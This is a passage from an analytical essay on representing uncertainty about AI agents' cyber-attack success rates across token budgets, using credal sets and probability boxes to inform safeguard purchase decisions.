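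For the organisation, testing would usually resolve the dispute about the weights. The ten runs at 100M tokens would have these results:

| Successes in ten runs | Range of weights on curve B afterwards | Expected loss without the safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01–0.06 | 5.2–6.2 | Decline at every weight |
| 1 | 0.06–0.28 | 6.2–10.7 | Still in doubt |
| 2 | 0.30–0.72 | 10.9–19.3 | Buy at every weight |

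More than two successes would make the case for buying even stronger. The decision would remain in doubt only after exactly one success, which has a 26% to 30% chance of happening. The test is worth between 0.75 and 2.5 units, depending on the weight, and about 1.5 units to an organisation that follows the worst-case rule and plans its response in advance. At the earlier scale of $10,000 per unit, even the lowest value is $7,500, far above the $200 cost of the runs.

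### Interval priors for language models

In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues applied credal sets to AI systems in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. They use a family of prior distributions for the model's success rate, rather than a single prior, and report the resulting range of reliability estimates.

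Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' simplest illustration is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5, which completed "The Last Ones" in three of AISI's ten runs. With a beta(α, β) prior, the posterior mean of the success rate is (3 + α)/(10 + α + β). If each parameter can be anywhere from 1 to 3, this estimate ranges from 29% to 43%. They give 31–38%, which is too narrow for that set of priors.

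The full model has three levels: the individual benchmark, the domain (programming or reasoning) and the language model as a whole. Benchmarks in the same domain share a prior, so results on one inform the estimate for another. Four more parameters describe the assessor's beliefs about the domain's average reliability and how closely its benchmarks cluster around that average. The assessor gives each parameter a range instead of a single value. A computer then tries many combinations and keeps the lowest and highest cumulative distributions, which form a probability box.

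It is hard to turn a vague belief into practical parameter ranges that match it. In one example, the assessor expects reliability between 80% and 90%, and the researchers express this by letting one parameter vary from 8 to 18 and another from 2 to 4. But 8 and 4 together imply an expected reliability of only 67%, well below the assessor's range, and someone who used the worst-case rule would base the decision on that kind of extreme combination.

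The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two programming and two reading benchmarks. The expected probability of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%. The probability of completing a run of tasks without a failure fell quickly as the run got longer. Its bounds widened up to about six tasks, then narrowed as at least one failure became almost certain. The mix of tasks could matter more than the prior. GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other, so its overall reliability depended heavily on which kind of task users would give it.

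In a simulation with a true reliability of 58.6%, the researchers compared their method with three single-prior methods. With 1,900 results and the correct mix of tasks, the median estimates from the different priors ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. The true value was outside this range but inside the wider 90% interval of 54.5% to 61.0%. The range of medians reflects only the choice of prior, and with this much data, chance variation in the sample matters more. With 19,000 results, the range shrank from 0.8 percentage points to about 0.1. Some of the medians reported for the larger sample are outside their own 90% intervals, so those figures must contain an error, but the theory does predict the narrowing.

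Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session and that results are independent, and they exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another. An evaluator could still use the method for break-in attempts by counting each complete attempt as one task, provided the agent kept no memory between attempts. More runs would then narrow the interval for the success rate at a tested budget, but if all the runs were at 1M tokens, the range of weights on curve B would stay at 0.1 to 0.4.

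## Showing a family of capability curves as a probability box

An analyst who cannot defend any particular weight on curve B may still be confident that the true success rate at each budget lies between the two curves. A probability box, or p-box, is a way to draw that kind of knowledge and calculate with it. It consists of a lower and an upper bound on a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that an uncertain quantity is no larger than a given value. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, define the box as every non-decreasing function F that satisfies

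F₋(t) ≤ F(t) ≤ F₊(t) for all t

where F₋ and F₊ are the two bounds. Engineers use p-boxes for quantities such as the height of a wave or the stiffness of soil. A capability curve fits the definition if the uncertain quantity is the effort that an attack needs.

### The effort an attack needs

Suppose the agent needs T tokens to break in, where T varies randomly between attempts. An attempt with a budget of *t* tokens succeeds when T is at most *t*, so the success probability with that budget is the probability that T is at most *t*. On curve B, for example, 10% of attempts need at most 10M tokens, and another 15% need between 10M and 100M.

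This works only if success within one budget counts as success at every larger budget. AISI's scoring meets that condition, but Li and colleagues' scoring does not. A curve that falls as the budget grows is not a cumulative distribution. But an attacker with 100M tokens can stop at 10M, so the analyst can use the best success rate at any budget up to *t*, which never falls as *t* grows.

Textbook distributions rise to 100%, but curve A levels off at 5%. If that plateau is permanent, no number of tokens would be enough in the other 95% of attempts, and the analyst can treat T as infinite there. The definition above allows this because neither bound has to reach 100%. The average number of tokens needed is then infinite too, so the budget that gives a 5% or 10% chance of success is a more useful measure.

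GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of AISI's ten runs. For the seven that failed, we know only that T is more than 100M tokens, and perhaps no number would have been enough. Statisticians call such data censored. Ferson and colleagues replace each censored value with the whole range it could occupy, which here is everything above 100M. Up to 100M tokens, the box for these ten runs is a single line that climbs to 30%. Beyond that, it covers everything from 30% to 100%. Drawing narrower bounds there requires assumptions about the shape of the curve.

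METR's curves fall as tasks get longer. They are cumulative distributions turned upside down, because the chance of failure, 1 − p(t), rises with task length. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) plots both rising and falling curves, and notes that most risk assessments use falling ones because people want to know how likely a quantity is to be at least a certain size. If METR's 50% horizon for a model is between 1 and 16 hours and β is 1, the box gives a success rate between 20% and 80% on a four-hour task.

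### Building and reading the box

To build a box from a list of curves, the analyst takes the lowest and highest success probabilities across the curves at each budget. Ferson and colleagues call the result an envelope. Curves A and B never cross, so they form its edges.

| Tokens per attempt | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width (points) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% |
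| 10M | 4% | 10% | 6 | 5.2% |
| 100M | 5% | 25% | 20 | 9% |
| 1B | 5% | 45% | 40 | 13% |

A vertical line through the box shows the range of success rates at one budget, and the width of that range is the second-order spread. At 100M tokens, the range is 5% to 25%. Sampling randomness does not widen the range, because the height of each curve already accounts for it.

A horizontal line gives the range of budgets for one success rate. The line at 10% meets the upper edge at 10M tokens and never meets the lower edge, so a 10% chance of success takes at least 10M tokens and may not be achievable at any budget. The line at 5% meets the upper edge at about 2.4M tokens and the lower edge at 100M. This reading is useful to a defender who wants to know how much an attacker would have to spend. At AISI's average price, 100M tokens cost around $20, so the analyst could label the axis in dollars. If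 the price fell to a tenth, the box would move left on that axis, and the range for an attacker spending $20 would widen from 5–25% to 5–45%.

The 2.4M figure comes from treating each curve as a straight line between the budgets in the table, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. Under the same assumption, success at 50M tokens is between 4.7% and 20.5%. If we assume only that the curves never fall, that range widens to between 4% (curve A's value at 10M) and 25% (curve B's value at 100M).

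The averaged curve always lies inside the box. Here it is one fifth of the way up from the lower edge at every budget, because curve B has a weight of 0.2. The middle of the box is the correct average only if A and B are equally likely, but someone who sees only the edges might take it as the best estimate. At 100M tokens the middle is 15%, which would justify the 10-unit safeguard.

### Calculating with the box

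Suppose the organisation does not know how many tokens an attacker will use on a single attempt. Its analyst assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1M tokens, 0.3 to 10M and 0.2 to 100M.

1. On the lower edge, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.2%.
2. On the upper edge, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.
3. On the averaged curve, it succeeds with probability 4.4%.

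The expected loss without the safeguard is therefore between 3.2 and 9 units. Even the upper bound is below the safeguard's price of 10, so the organisation should decline it whatever the weight on curve B. The box is enough to show this, so there is no need to debate the weights.

Suppose a colleague proposes a third curve, C, with success rates of 4%, 6%, 7% and 7% at the four budgets. It starts above curve B and drops below it at a little over 2M tokens. Curve C gives the attack a 5.2% chance of success, so B's 9% is still the highest probability from any single curve. But the upper edge of the box now follows C at 1M tokens and B at the larger budgets, and the same calculation for that edge gives 0.5 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 10%.

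None of the three curves gives 10%, nor does any weighted average of them. If the safeguard cost 9.5 units, the organisation should decline it under every curve, but it would buy the safeguard if it applied the worst-case rule to the box. Iskandar proves that, in general, the range of expected values from a full p-box is at least as wide as the range from the distributions used to build it.

A narrower box would not solve the problem, because at every budget some curve touches each edge. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying practical uncertainty representations*, show that a box built this way is the tightest one that contains the original set. Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich (2012), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Engineering Analyses*, call a p-box a "crude but computationally convenient" description of a credal set. When the list of curves is short, as it is here, an analyst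 can avoid the error by calculating the result on each curve separately.

### What the envelope leaves out

One piece of information a probability box leaves out is the weight on each curve. Curves A and B produce the same box whether B has a weight of 0.2 or 0.9, although the predictive probability at 100M tokens is 9% with the first weight and 23% with the second. With only two curves, a reader can work out the weights if the average is drawn inside the box, because its height between the two curves shows how much weight each has. With three or more, many different sets of weights can give the same average.

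The box also omits which points belong to the same curve. If tests at 10M tokens established a success rate of 4%, an analyst who considered only A and B would conclude that A was right and expect 5% at 100M. An analyst who had only the box would still have to allow anything from 5% to 25%, because the box includes the curve discussed earlier that follows A up to 10M tokens and then rises to 25% at 100M. An analyst therefore cannot work out the value of a test from a box, although the box may be the more prudent picture if nobody has good grounds to exclude such a curve.

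Comparing options raises the same difficulty. For one attempt at 100M tokens, the expected loss is 5 to 25 units with no safeguard and 8 to 18 with the partial safeguard, which costs 5.5 units and stops half of the successful attacks. Subtracting one range from the other makes the partial safeguard look anywhere from 13 units worse to 17 units better. But both losses depend on the same unknown curve, so the partial safeguard is 3 units worse if the curve is A and 7 units better if it is B. Iskandar warns that calculating the value of perfect information requires preserving such links between the options.

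Finally, the edges of a box reveal little about the shape of the curves inside it. Uncertainty for Engineers' *Imprecise probabilistic models of uncertainty* distinguishes two types of box. A parametric (or distributional) p-box keeps a formula and gives a range for at least one of its parameters. A distribution-free p-box includes every possible curve between the edges. METR's curve with *h* between 1 and 16 hours and β fixed at 1 gives a parametric box. If tests showed a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks, *h* would have to be 1 hour, and success on four-hour tasks would be 20%. In a distribution-free box with the same edges, success on four-hour tasks could be from 20% to 50%.

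The two types also need different calculations. With a parametric box, a computer searches through the parameter values and simulates the chance outcomes for each one. With a distribution-free box, it picks random heights between 0 and 100% and takes the horizontal slice of the box at each height. For an attacker with 100M tokens, slices below 5% mean certain success, slices above 25% mean certain failure, and slices in between allow either outcome. Converting a parametric box into a distribution-free one is easy, but it discards the formula, which is hard to recover from the edges.

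Curves with two uncertain parameters usually cross, even when they share a formula. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and β is between 0.7 and 1. The steepest curve (β = 1) has the higher success rate on a four-hour task (80% against 73%), but the flattest (β = 0.7) does on a 64-hour task (27% against 20%). The upper edge of the box passes through 80% and 27%, which no single curve in the family does. According to Ferson and colleagues, most families of distributions need four or more crossing curves to form the edges.

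### Envelope or average?

Ferson and colleagues prefer envelopes to averages when the right model is in doubt. They argue that a weighted average combines incompatible theories into a distribution that no theory supports, and that it can understate the risk of extreme results. They add that not knowing which model is correct does not mean that each is correct part of the time.

This is a fair warning against reading the 9% as a frequency. A careful Bayesian doesn't read it that way and keeps the curves separate until the end, as in the case of repeated attempts. Ferson and colleagues mention this defence but reject it for anyone who wants the final probabilities to be frequencies. A decision about one attack does not require them to be. Their argument is stronger when nobody can justify the weights.

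Envelopes also have a weakness, because the widest estimate determines the result. If one colleague insisted that the success rate at 100M tokens could be anything from 0 to 100%, the box would cover that whole range, however good the evidence for A and B. Ferson and colleagues add that enveloping is reliable only if at least one of the original estimates is right.

### Firm bounds and confidence bands

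The edges of a p-box can be firm limits or statistical ones, and the two look identical on a chart. The edges of the box around A and B are firm limits if the true curve lies between them. Whether it does is a judgment, and people tend to make such judgments too confidently. Ferson and colleagues cite research in which ranges that people considered 98% certain to contain the true value missed it 20–45% of the time.

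Evaluators can instead derive a band from test runs. One method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits, places the band's edges the same distance above and below the observed curve at every point. With 15 independent runs, that distance is 34 percentage points for 95% confidence. If evaluators repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of the bands would contain the entire true curve. Ferson and colleagues stress that a box made this way is not guaranteed to contain the true curve, and that the consequences for later calculations are not fully clear.

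A simultaneous band covers the entire curve at its stated confidence level, while a pointwise band guarantees that level only at each budget separately. If evaluators used separate runs at four budgets and drew an exact 95% interval at each, all four intervals would contain the true rates only about 81% of the time. They would need intervals of about 98.7% at each budget to be 95% sure of all four.

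Claude Opus 4.5 completed "The Last Ones" in none of 15 runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band therefore extends from 0 to 34% at every budget up to 100M tokens, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval at 100M alone is 0–22%. The wider band is unnecessary here because success cannot fall as the budget grows, so the 22% upper limit at 100M also applies to every smaller budget. Neither limit applies beyond 100M, where the success rate could be as high as 100%.

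### Separate curves, percentile lines and nested boxes

An analyst can plot many individual curves instead of an envelope. Two-stage Monte Carlo simulation produces them by drawing a possible curve at random, then simulating chance outcomes on that curve. Helton and colleagues used it to study a coastal dike. They knew eight properties of the dike and the weather only as ranges. They drew 10,000 random combinations of values and simulated ten million pairs of wave height and steepness for each combination. They also ran all 256 combinations of the ranges' endpoints, then plotted 50 of the resulting curves together with the extremes.

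The random combinations gave a yearly failure probability of at most about 1.8%, but the endpoint combinations reached 4.3%. The outermost of many sampled curves is therefore not a firm bound. Sampling is more likely to miss a risky curve if that curve has a low weight. If only one of a hundred equally weighted curves rose steeply, a plot of 50 randomly drawn curves would leave it out about 60% of the time.

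Percentile lines summarise a crowded plot. Helton and colleagues calculate them by taking the chosen percentile of the success or failure probabilities at each position on the horizontal axis. In the running example, where curves A and B have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the median and 75th percentile lines are both curve A, and the 95th percentile line is curve B. A chart of the middle half of the distribution would therefore show only curve A, with no spread. Percentile lines can also combine pieces of different curves. If A, B and C were equally likely, the median success rates would be 2%, 6%, 7% and 7%, which match none of the three curves.

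Nested boxes show how the range grows as the analyst relaxes an assumption. Beer and colleagues describe them as a way to consider several degrees of imprecision in one analysis. The table below applies this idea to the predictive probability, using the earlier ranges of weights for curve B.

| Tokens per attempt | Weight 0.15–0.24 | Weight 0.1–0.4 | Any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 4.9–5.4% | 4.6–6.4% | 4–10% |
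| 100M | 8–9.8% | 7–13% | 5–25% |
| 1B | 11–14.6% | 9–21% | 5–45% |

If a safeguard is priced at 10 units, a board using the inner box would decline it at 100M tokens and buy it at 1B. A board using only the middle box would have no clear answer at either budget. Because the middle and inner boxes contain averages, the true success rate can fall outside them. At 100M tokens, the true rate is 5% if curve A is right and 25% if curve B is right, and both values are outside these two boxes.

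The structure inside the outer box can matter a lot. In a second version of the dike study, Helton and colleagues supposed that five equally credible experts had given different ranges for three of the uncertain properties. The outer limits on the yearly probability of failure stayed at 0 and 4.3%, but the upper bound on the chance that this probability exceeded 2% fell from 100% to 2.4%.

The best display depends on the decision:

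| Decision | Display | Figure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a known budget, with trusted weights | Averaged curve | 9% at 100M tokens |
| One attempt, with disputed weights | Box or nested boxes | 5–25%, or 7–13% for weights of 0.1–0.4 |
| Threshold verdict with a 5% tolerance | 95th percentile line | 25%, over a 10% limit |
| Repeated attempts | Separate curves with their weights | 51% chance of a success in ten attempts |
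| Whether to test first | Separate curves with their weights | Ten runs worth 1.9 units |

A plain box is also enough for some threshold decisions. Destercke and colleagues point out that p-boxes are sufficient when the only question is whether a quantity crosses a threshold. Here, the box gives exact bounds of 5% and 25% on the chance that an attack needs no more than 100M tokens. Without any weights, a regulator could clear the system under a 30% limit and flag it under a 3% limit, but would need weights under a 10% limit, which falls between the bounds.

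### How people read these charts

The choice of display also affects what readers believe. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 480 people climate forecasts either as shaded interval bands or as 9 or 22 separate lines. People who saw bands were more likely to think that the forecasts followed a bell curve, with most near the middle, and they perceived a narrower range of plausible outcomes. Separate lines helped people recognise the real pattern, including when the forecasts formed two clusters.

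Curves A and B are an extreme case of two clusters. A shaded box between them would probably make many readers think the most likely success rate at 100M tokens is near 15%, although the analyst thinks the rate is either 5% or 25%. Readers may also not know what the box represents. One of the forecasting experts Zou and colleagues interviewed said that people often cannot tell whether a reported range covers all the results or is a statistical summary.

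Adding a line for the average might create a different problem by leading people to discount the uncertainty. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared several displays with and without such a line, and its authors expected this effect. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) leaves open whether people can mentally combine separate sampled curves into a band. None of these studies tested decisions about AI capability curves, so a regulator planning to publish such charts would benefit from testing them on their intended users.

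Two labelled lines seem better than a shaded box for a board choosing a safeguard. In a second experiment with 900 people, Zou and colleagues varied the width or opacity of nine lines to show their weights, and people still recognised the overall pattern. But very faint lines made the range look narrower. Curve B should not be faint, even though its weight is only 0.2, because it accounts for 5 of the 9 units of expected loss at 100M tokens.
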